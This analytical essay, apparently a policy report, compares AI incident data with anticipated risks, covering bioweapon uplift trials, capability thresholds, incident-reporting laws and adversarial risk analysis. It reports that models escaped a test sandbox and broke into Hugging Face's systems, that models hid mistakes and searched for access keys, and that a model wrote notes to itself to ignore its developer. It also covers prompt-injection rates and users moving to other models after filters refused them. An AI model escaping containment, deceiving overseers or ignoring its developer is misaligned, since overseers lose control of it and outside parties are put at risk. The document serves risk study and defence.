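Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44 per cent of mentions, against 27 per cent of incidents) and about technical failures and limitations (37 per cent, against 24). A developer can see these problems while testing a model alone. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which made up 15 per cent of incidents, depend on what other people later do with the model. MIT's definition of this category also covers humiliating or sexual imagery, so it includes sexualised deepfakes.

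Rao and colleagues call malicious use and misinformation blind spots for both developers and researchers. The evidence for this is good for developers but weaker for researchers, whose 17 per cent for malicious use is not far below 22 per cent. The incidents come from press reports, and the press is more likely to cover fake videos than a slow loss of jobs. Rao and colleagues accept this, and think researchers may be right to give slow social harms more space than these harms get in the incident reports.

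The share of a list devoted to a risk is also an unreliable measure of concern, because a developer could write ten lines about kinds of bias and one about fraud and still consider fraud the worst danger. Researchers wrote many of the frameworks in the MIT repository after the incidents had begun, so the comparison shows what people emphasised rather than what they foresaw.

The last row is the most useful for judging the two approaches. Emotional dependence on chatbots falls under overreliance, which made up 7 per cent of the risks researchers listed but only 2 per cent of incidents, about 17 of the 869. An organisation that set its priorities by incidents in January 2025 would have put this category last, months before reports of chatbot delusions became common. Using the researchers' lists, it would have ranked the category somewhat higher, but still well below malicious use.

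### Biological weapons

The prediction that has most influenced AI developers' safety rules was about biological attacks. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that within two to three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps for a large-scale attack. The three years ended in July 2026 with no publicly known attack of this kind. That doesn't show the prediction was wrong, because Amodei was forecasting what AI would be able to do, and a model could have that ability without anyone using it.

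The best direct evidence on ability comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that laboratories commonly use as a tool. All participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests switched off.

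Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, they would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance.

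There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked in the study. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

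The participants also had an easier task than a terrorist would in some ways. Someone else had equipped the laboratory and bought the materials, and they did not have to join the steps into one continuous process.

### What newer models can do

Models have improved a great deal since that summer. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

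The evidence behind these judgements is mixed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent on a test of practical virology questions, on which human experts averaged 22 per cent. But Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on the same test, and those models gave novices little measurable help. Biology experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median usefulness rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills knowledge gaps in neighbouring fields.

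They also found that it gave overconfident plans and guessed at some figures. Users who knew the subject tended to catch these errors, but others carried them forward. A novice may therefore gain less from a better model than its test scores suggest. However, nobody has published a trial on the scale of Hong and colleagues' with a 2026 model. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

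Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse, drawn from its own records, describes five cases of biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons. One researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Another used Claude to redesign toxins for a national programme and asked it to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers meant harm.

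All five were working scientists, several with state support, not the lone novices that earlier safeguards were mostly meant to stop. But Anthropic had gone looking for such scientists. One of its searches covered 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like that can't show how many novices there are, so the five cases don't settle whether the threat model focused on the wrong people.

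### Why nothing happening is hard to interpret

The absence of a biological attack has at least four possible explanations, and each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Prevention worked | Capable people gave up when safeguards stopped them, and harm is more common where safeguards are missing |
| Attackers are slow | People are recruiting, buying equipment or practising, and other predicted harms took years to arrive |
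| The threat is weak | Strong models without safeguards give people little help in realistic trials |
| Detection failed | Monitors miss planted test cases, or one organisation finds cases that another missed |

More than one of these can be true, and the answer may change as models improve.

Developers' filters probably don't explain why novices made no weapons with the models of mid-2025, because participants in Hong and colleagues' trial got little measurable help even with the filters off. Filters are a more plausible explanation for the models of 2026, but the number of requests a filter blocks is a poor measure of how many attacks it prevented. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the blocks on biology requests to the model by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still blocked research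 that could be used for weapons as well as medicine, so most of the earlier blocks were presumably on harmless work.

A block may also send the user to another model. One of Anthropic's five cases involved a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude. Anthropic's filter stopped their requests for help making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, and in May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts. The operator returned within days and began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and the research continued. The filters worked better in the bird flu case because they confined the researcher to old, weak models that could do little more than clerical work.

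Slow attackers are plausible because the harms that did occur took time. About a year and a half passed between Fang's demonstration and the first known espionage campaign, and over two years between Greshake's paper and real injections. A biological attack takes more preparation than either. Suppose, for illustration, that the threat is real and the first attack comes, on average, three years after the models become good enough. The chance of no attack in the first year is then e^(−1/3), or 72 per cent. Someone who began with even odds on whether the threat was real should still give it a 42 per cent chance after a year without an attack, and a 12 per cent chance after six.

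Some harms are easier to miss than others. A deepfake has to reach many voters to decide an election, so researchers are unlikely to miss it, although they may misjudge its effect. A failed attempt to grow a pathogen may leave no public trace. Anthropic points out that even a successful attack could escape notice if the attacker used a virus that already circulates naturally. Investigators who did recognise an attack might never learn that the attacker had used AI.

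Developers could measure part of this gap by having trusted biologists pose as attackers, without telling the monitoring team, and counting how many the team catches. They could also compare records. When one developer bans a user for suspicious biology-related use, the others could check whether the same person appeared on their systems that month.

A larger version of Hong and colleagues' trial could test whether safeguards are stopping novices or whether novices pose little threat even without them. It would need three groups: one with the internet alone, one with a current model and its safeguards, and one with the same model without them. If only the last group did much better than the first, the safeguards would be keeping novices from getting useful help. If all three did about equally badly, the threat from novices would be weak for now, with or without safeguards. The trial couldn't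 show how many people want to make a weapon, or what a trained scientist could do with the same model.

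## Should AI developers act on threats that have not yet been observed?

A better biology trial would take months, and by then developers would have released newer models. So developers have to decide on safeguards before they know why no attack has happened.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote for governments after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI sometimes improves suddenly, so governments often have to make decisions with little evidence. Early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to prevent the harm.

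In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned more strongly about the danger of acting early, saying that governments could entrench ineffective or even harmful measures. A company that drops a useless safeguard after a year loses the money it spent on it that year, but a useless law may last for decades and keep inspectors busy with the wrong things.

The February edition also shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. It covered research up to December 2025 and judged that AI systems could not yet permanently escape human control. By July 2026, models in an OpenAI test had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. This was far short of a permanent loss of control, but closer to it than most readers would have expected by then.

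Waiting helps only if it produces evidence, and another year without a rare attack may produce very little.

The 2025 edition mentioned two ways to ease the dilemma. A developer can promise to add safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, or governments can require evidence of safety before a developer releases a model. When there is no good evidence either way, the developer can go ahead under the promise but not under the requirement.

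### When a demand for evidence delays action

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments can set the standard of evidence too high. They accept that policy needs evidence, but worry that a high standard leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that companies have exploited this before. Calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay regulation and protect the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985.

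"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" concludes that regulators should start by making it easier to find and study risks. It lists 15 goals, including incident reports, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. It also finds that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US all had substantial room to do more.

The comparison with tobacco has a weakness. Cigarette companies were disputing existing evidence, because the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. No comparable evidence exists for an AI-assisted pandemic. People who ask for evidence are also sometimes right. Mueller and Stewart asked for evidence about nuclear terrorism, and the most alarming forecasts they criticised did not come true.

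But the comparison holds in another way, because companies often have evidence that nobody else can see. Cigarette makers knew more about smoking than they admitted, and AI developers know more about their models than outsiders do. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had done things like hiding mistakes and looking for other people's access keys. The earliest had happened the previous October, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Anyone outside OpenAI looking for evidence of such behaviour in the spring could not have found these cases.

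### Paying for better evidence

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 co-authors argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, that policy should produce evidence as well as follow it. They propose that governments encourage developers to test models before release and publish more about their safety practices. They also want governments to monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Several of the co-authors also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which starts from the evidence dilemma.

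An invented example shows what evidence can be worth. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and works perfectly. There is a 20 per cent chance that the threat is real, and if it is, each year without the safeguard costs an average of $60 million. A $1 million study would settle the question within a year. These are the expected costs, in millions of dollars:

| Plan | First year | Second year | Total |
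| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Use the safeguard, no study | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Do the study, then decide | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Use the safeguard during the study, then decide | 11 | 2 | 13 |

The expected cost falls to $2 million in the second year because there is only a 20 per cent chance that the developer will still need the safeguard. The best plan is to act early while studying the threat, which avoids most of the dilemma.

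The plan depends on someone removing the safeguard if the study finds no threat. If nobody does, the total is $21 million, which is worse than never doing the study. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of entrenchment. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026), OpenAI proposes a similar approach for governments, which would agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI improves. By the same logic, governments also need a way to drop rules that turn out to be unnecessary.

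No study can settle whether a terrorist group will decide to use a model next year. But if a study shows that the model gives no real help, the group's decision matters much less.

Bommasani and Casper both contributed to the 2026 edition of the safety report. It makes no recommendations but describes how China, the EU and the US have begun to use safety tests, disclosure rules and incident reports to get evidence faster. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what developers should have to do until that evidence arrives.

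### Preparing for failure instead of predicting it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who studied the election deepfakes, are more sceptical of acting on unobserved threats. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They think nobody can give a meaningful probability for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI, so governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. They prefer policies that would help in many possible futures.

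Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience above all, and they would put many defences outside the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can check the sender and the link. They also oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because one failure could then affect everyone.

The 2025 espionage campaign supports part of this, since Claude was badly placed to detect an attack that arrived as innocent-looking tasks. But what followed fits poorly with the argument about slow adoption, because the attackers Anthropic investigated took less than a year to adopt AI, though hospitals and banks may take years.

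Resilience also takes time to build, so someone has to choose in advance what to prepare for. A city can't build spare hospital beds in the week an epidemic starts. Resilience is also a poor substitute for prevention if the first failure could kill millions of people.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that many preparations, such as Brown and Cox's resilient power grid, work against threats nobody has described in detail. AI developers have also come to support some of these preparations. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes an open letter whose signatories predicted more frequent and complicated AI attacks and urged defenders to use AI now to fix weaknesses that had built up over years.

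In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Both sides agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting were worthwhile, and that very powerful AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived that soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about how fast AI will improve and spread, and events can help settle that.

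### Safeguards triggered by what a model can do

The largest AI developers already act on some threats before anyone has carried them out. They set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. The developer starts with a threat model, such as a novice who wants to make a known virus, and tests whether its AI could give that person significant help. If it could, or if the developer can't rule that out, the developer adds the safeguards.

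Bengio and colleagues compare the frameworks that 12 developers had published by late 2025. These are three of them:

| Framework | Threshold | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 | High: the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier | Adds safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 | Critical: the model could open new routes to severe harm | Adds safeguards during development |
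| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 2.2 | Level 3: a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse | Protects the model better against theft, misuse or both |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0 | Critical capability levels, with earlier alert thresholds | Looks for early warnings, then adds protection |

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, which now has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and for help with new ones. In February 2026 it also dropped a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would do little good if its competitors carried on.

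These thresholds don't require anyone to have been hurt. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a new model would help novices make weapons. Some of these safeguards may have been premature, since models from that summer later gave novices little measurable help in Hong and colleagues' trial. OpenAI went further that December and began planning as though each new model could pose a High risk in cybersecurity, according to Coulton (2025) in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*.

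A developer can apply a capability threshold without estimating the probability of an attack, which homeland security analysts could never settle. But without that probability, the developer can't work out how much a safeguard is worth when the threshold is reached. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks, unlike safety rules in aviation and nuclear power, typically set no numerical limit on risk.

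The thresholds also cover only some harms. OpenAI's framework concentrates on harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops slowly, so it is unlikely to qualify, even if it affects many people. Bengio and colleagues add that the frameworks focus less on unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent.

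The developer also assesses its own decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to check such decisions before a release, and few outside assessments of whether developers keep their promises.

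Incidents mostly influence these frameworks later, when they show that a safeguard failed or that the threat model left something out. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk after incidents in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough. The guidelines include investigations of misalignment incidents alongside technical safeguards and rules for staff. OpenAI wants safety cases to be a condition for continuing its most advanced training runs.

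### A pause after an incident

OpenAI had good reason to look at incidents in 2026. It had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards off. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed environment for running risky software. Instead, they exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to attack it.

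eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was therefore responding to both an observed incident and a capability that a model might have.

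OpenAI removed many of the connections that models could use to reach the internet during training, but kept some for measurements, logs and identity checks. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and connected to another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October.

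OpenAI had AI agents attack its own training environment to look for other ways out. The agents found flaws in nearly all the remaining services that gave limited access to the internet, according to Ifeng's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. If OpenAI had fixed only the error that the model used in September, most of the other routes would have stayed open. This resembles displacement, although a model doesn't need to be hostile to find another route, only to have a task that is easier with internet access.

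OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, also describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An incident prompted the pause, but OpenAI chose the repairs partly by modelling what a determined attacker inside the sandbox could do.

It could have done this earlier. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought basic controls would have prevented many of these incidents. Engineers use sandboxes because they expect some programs to try to get out, so escape was a familiar threat. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both inadequate controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

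Waiting for an incident worked reasonably well in September because the incident was small. It exposed a hole in the sandbox and led to a pause of only 11 days. The pause would have been much less useful if the model had first copied itself to computers that OpenAI didn't control.

### A change of encryption before any attack

Less than three months later, two developers acted without waiting for an incident. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported no attack that used the weaknesses and saw no immediate threat to the public.

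They nevertheless brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They had planned to finish in several years, but now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. The newer US standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

The threat-vulnerability-consequence formula helps explain the decision. The developers had learned that some attacks could succeed, which raised their estimate of P(S|A), the chance that an attack succeeds if someone tries it. They had no count of past attempts from which to estimate P(A), the chance that someone would try. But they pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do research, so others might find the same weaknesses.

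Counting known attacks would be a particularly bad way to judge the risk here, because a spy who copies encrypted messages and reads them on his own computer leaves no sign that he has broken the code. He can also store messages now and read them once he has a method. The companies haven't named the algorithms, so it isn't clear whether the weaknesses would let a spy read stored messages. If so, changing the encryption after the first known attack would not protect messages he had already copied.

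Acting early was also relatively cheap. Organisations already needed to replace the older methods because of quantum computers, and the US standards agency had proposed to phase them out by 2035. If nobody else finds the weaknesses for ten years, the companies will have spent money sooner than necessary, but most of it won't be wasted. The new methods protect against spies, criminals and quantum computers, so adopting them is close to the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

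Outsiders can't easily judge how urgent the move to post-quantum cryptography is, because the companies are keeping their methods secret. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) described the statement as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent. But three days before the statement, the US government had called for a faster transition, backed by eight companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

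Cryptographers have long tried to break one another's methods, and they abandon a method when someone shows that it is weak, even if no attacker has exploited the weakness. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. It also described a better attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

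The case for early action is weaker when the evidence is less definite. A mathematical proof that a code can be broken shows that an attack is possible, but an AI model's high score on a virology test does not show whether a novice could grow a virus. Safeguards against biological misuse also block some legitimate research, whereas users lose little from a successful change of encryption.

### What the law requires

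Laws in Europe and the United States now require the largest developers both to assess risks in advance and to report incidents.

| Law | Status | Before any harm | After an incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and powers to fine their developers in August 2026 | Assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most powerful models | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
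| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Report within 72 hours |

A Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU Act. It is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. Signatories that build the most powerful models agree to look at four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Their deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

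- Two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- Five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model
- Ten days for a death
- Fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

California places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This reporting is important because the Hugging Face incident began inside OpenAI, with models in a test, and a law covering only released products would not have applied to it.

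The laws rely heavily on frameworks that developers write themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria, note that new legislation increasingly treats them as a way to hold companies to account. California requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes but lets it choose most of the thresholds, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers legal requirements, while its separate *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently.

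Mandatory incident reports may also miss the events that developers could learn most from. Most of California's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, an unreleased model had written notes to itself, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such notes. Nobody was hurt, and lawyers could argue about whether the notes made a catastrophe materially more likely.

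OpenAI published that case voluntarily. Chen told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI now aims to publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, will take longer. Any employee can flag an incident and appeal to senior leaders if others decide not to disclose it.

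Near misses like these are more useful for setting priorities than a count of deaths, which will be zero for most models. A developer can check whether its next model writes fewer such notes. Comparing developers is harder, because those that look more carefully will find more near misses. A rule that punished every reported near miss would encourage companies not to look.

The penalties differ greatly. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, that could be $600 million. The state laws have also faced federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task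 force to challenge state AI laws in court.

These duties for model developers don't apply to the invented company with the billing agent, because it uses a model that someone else built. If a criminal stole its customers' records, privacy laws would probably require it to report the theft. The company can decide whether to pay for a barrier before that happens.

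## How can incident data and attacker models be combined into one set of priorities?

The company can't choose a barrier from its incident log alone, because attackers may adapt to whichever barrier it buys. It can use the log to see what attackers do now, tests to measure how often attacks would get past each barrier, and a model of the attackers to estimate how they would adapt.

Suppose the agent now reads web pages as well as emails. In the company's log, 90 per cent of injection attempts came by email and 10 per cent by web page. In red-team tests, injections succeed 20 per cent of the time by email and 5 per cent by web page. For the same price, the company can buy an email barrier, which cuts the success rate by email to 2 per cent and leaves web pages at 5, or a general barrier, which cuts both to 4. (These figures are invented too, and replace the earlier ones for attacks.)

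| Defence | Success rate if attempts stay 90% email | Success rate if attackers switch to the weaker route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.5% | 20% |
| Email barrier | 2.3% | 5% |
| General barrier | 4% | 4% |

The 2.3 per cent is (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 5). The email barrier is better if attackers carry on as before, but the general barrier is better if they switch. Similarly, a defender should concentrate spending when protecting against storms and spread it out when protecting against a strategic attacker.

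A break-even calculation shows whether to buy a barrier. Suppose each successful attack costs $200,000 and either barrier costs $100,000 a year. The general barrier prevents 16 successes in every 100 attempts by attackers who switch. That saves an average of $32,000 per attempt, so the barrier pays for itself at about three attempts a year. The break-even point is between three and three and a half attempts a year for either barrier, whether or not attackers switch. An estimate of the number of attempts is therefore enough to decide whether a barrier is worth buying, but choosing between the two depends on how attackers respond.

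The log gives a rough number of attempts, if the company notices them, but it can't show how attackers will respond to a barrier they haven't faced.

### Working through the attacker's decision

Adversarial risk analysis is a method for estimating that response. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, explain how a defender can derive attack probabilities from what she knows about the attacker's aims and beliefs:

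1. She sets out her own decision: the possible defences, how much she values each outcome, and how likely each attack is to succeed against each defence. The only thing missing is the probability of each attack.
2. She sets out the attacker's decision in the same way, with his options, what he would gain, and his own view of his chances.
3. She doesn't know his values or beliefs exactly, so she gives each a range and says how likely the different parts of the range are.
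4. A computer draws one value from each range and works out which attack would be best for an attacker with those values and beliefs. It repeats this thousands of times.
5. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is her probability for that attack.

If the attacker can see the defence before he acts, she repeats the calculation for each defence *d*:

P(attack *a*, given *d*) ≈ draws in which *a* is his best choice against *d* ÷ all draws

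The method calculates the probability of attack as an output, as the National Academies' committee had demanded of the bioterrorism assessment. It also addresses DHS's objection that the committee's models gave terrorists knowledge they might not have, because the defender can include an attacker who is wrong about which attack would work. Standard game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, which Rios and Rios Insua consider unrealistic when both sides are trying to hide them.

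Their worked example is about whether the US government should put undercover marshals on all flights. Terrorists must decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing what the government has chosen. A hijacking succeeds 10 per cent of the time with marshals and 80 per cent without. The government values the outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | No successful hijacking | Successful hijacking |
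| --- | --- | --- |
| Marshals | 80 | 0 |
| No marshals | 100 | 10 |

The government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it faces one class of terrorist and a 20 per cent chance that it faces another, with different values and beliefs. In 10,000 draws for each class, attempting a hijacking was the better choice for the first class 84 per cent of the time and for the second 39 per cent. The overall probability of an attempt is therefore (0.8 × 0.84) + (0.2 × 0.39), or 75 per cent. At that probability, using marshals has an expected value of 74.0, compared with 45.9 for not using them, so the government should use them.

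The 75 per cent figure depends on many assumptions, but changing it would have little effect on the decision. If *p* is the probability of an attempt, using marshals is worth 80 − 8*p* and not using them is worth 100 − 72*p*, so marshals are better whenever *p* is above about 31 per cent. They would still be better if every terrorist belonged to the less eager class.

The terrorists' choice depends on whether they expect marshals, which depends on what they think the government expects of them, and in principle this reasoning never ends. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to add. The defender then treats the remaining possibilities as equally likely, or makes some other neutral assumption, and checks whether a different assumption would change the advice.

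The extra realism can change the advice. Gil and Parra-Arnau (2019), in *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, asked when a security agency should let software pick out suspicious internet users instead of having investigators check profiles by hand. Adversarial risk analysis generally led to more cautious advice about using the software than standard game theory did, but it needed more computing.

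The method still assumes that the attacker chooses the option he judges best. An analyst who doubts this can use the approach in *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, which drops the assumption.

### How exact does the estimate have to be?

*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applied event trees, Bayesian networks, decision trees, game theory and several combined methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. Merrick and Parnell found that directly judging what attackers will do is hard, especially when they adapt to the defence. Adversarial risk analysis and Parnell's own method, intelligent adversary risk analysis, break that judgement into smaller ones and show how the risk shifts when the defence changes. The examples were illustrative, so the comparison can't show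 which method predicts real attackers best.

Merrick and McLay (2010), in *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, show how much the attacker's response can matter. They started from an estimate that one in two billion containers entering the United States holds smuggled radioactive material, and assumed that half of these would lead to a dirty-bomb attack, each costing $40 billion. The expected loss is therefore $10 per container.

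Screening costs $6 per container. The detectors catch 80 per cent of real threats, but also go off for 2.5 per cent of harmless containers, since goods such as ceramic tiles are slightly radioactive. After an alarm, the expected loss from leaving the container unopened is only about $320, while opening it costs $600. On these figures, inspectors shouldn't open it, so screening prevents nothing. An analyst who treats the threat as fixed should therefore advise against screening.

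Now suppose that smugglers would use containers more often if nobody screened them. If not screening multiplies the threat by *d*, the expected costs per container are:

- With screening: $10 + $6 = $16
- Without screening: $10 × *d*

Screening is cheaper if *d* is above 1.6, meaning the threat would rise by more than 60 per cent without screening. Merrick and McLay suggest the true value of *d* may be unknowable. They recommend finding the value at which the best decision changes. Officials then only have to judge whether *d* is above or below that value.

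That question is much easier to answer, but the switch point depends on the other estimates. It falls to 1.24 if an attack would cost $100 billion and rises to 3.4 if an attack would cost $10 billion. The recommended screening also works only as a deterrent, because nobody opens the containers that set off alarms. Smugglers who found this out would have no reason to be deterred.

Smugglers can also change what they send. PNNL, a US government laboratory, analysed a similar checkpoint as a game because an adversary partly controls the nature of the threat, which makes it hard to choose one standard threat for evaluating detectors. The company's red team has the same difficulty, and its success rates will be too low unless it adapts its attacks to each barrier.

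The company can calculate what share of attempts would have to come by web page before the general barrier became the better choice. If *w* is that share, the success rate with the email barrier is 2 + 3*w* per cent, which reaches the general barrier's 4 per cent when *w* is two-thirds. The engineers therefore only need to judge whether attackers would switch enough to raise the share from its current tenth to more than two-thirds.

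Incident data can then correct that judgement. Suppose the company buys the email barrier and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that all its attackers will switch to web pages and a 70 per cent chance that none will. If none switch, 10 per cent of attempts will still come by web page. So if the next attempt comes by web page, the chance that they have switched rises to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81 per cent. Real attackers are more mixed, so the company would need more than one attempt to be sure. Still, it could detect a change of route from far fewer attempts than it would need to detect a change in the overall rate.

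### Attackers who do more damage

The attackers who adapt may also do the most harm. Suppose 70 per cent of attempts come from criminals who post the same text everywhere and would steal $100,000 if they succeeded. They use the two routes in the same proportions as before. The other 30 per cent come from criminals who study the company, choose the weaker route and would steal $1 million.

| Defence | Attempts that succeed | Expected loss per attempt |
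| --- | --- | --- |
| Email barrier | 3.1% | $16,610 |
| General barrier | 4.0% | $14,800 |

The email barrier stops more attacks, so a company that ranked its defences by the number of incidents would buy it, even though the general barrier saves more money.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) takes this concern further. A company deploying AI agents lists the types of attacker it might face, gives each a weight, and works out each type's best attack on a proposed design. It then judges the design by the worst of those attacks. The attacker who wants to cause as much harm as possible determines the worst losses, even if most attackers only want money. This protects against rare saboteurs, but the result depends heavily on which attackers the company lists. If it includes a foreign intelligence service with unlimited patience, it may conclude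 that no affordable design is good enough.

### Models of what AI adds to an attack

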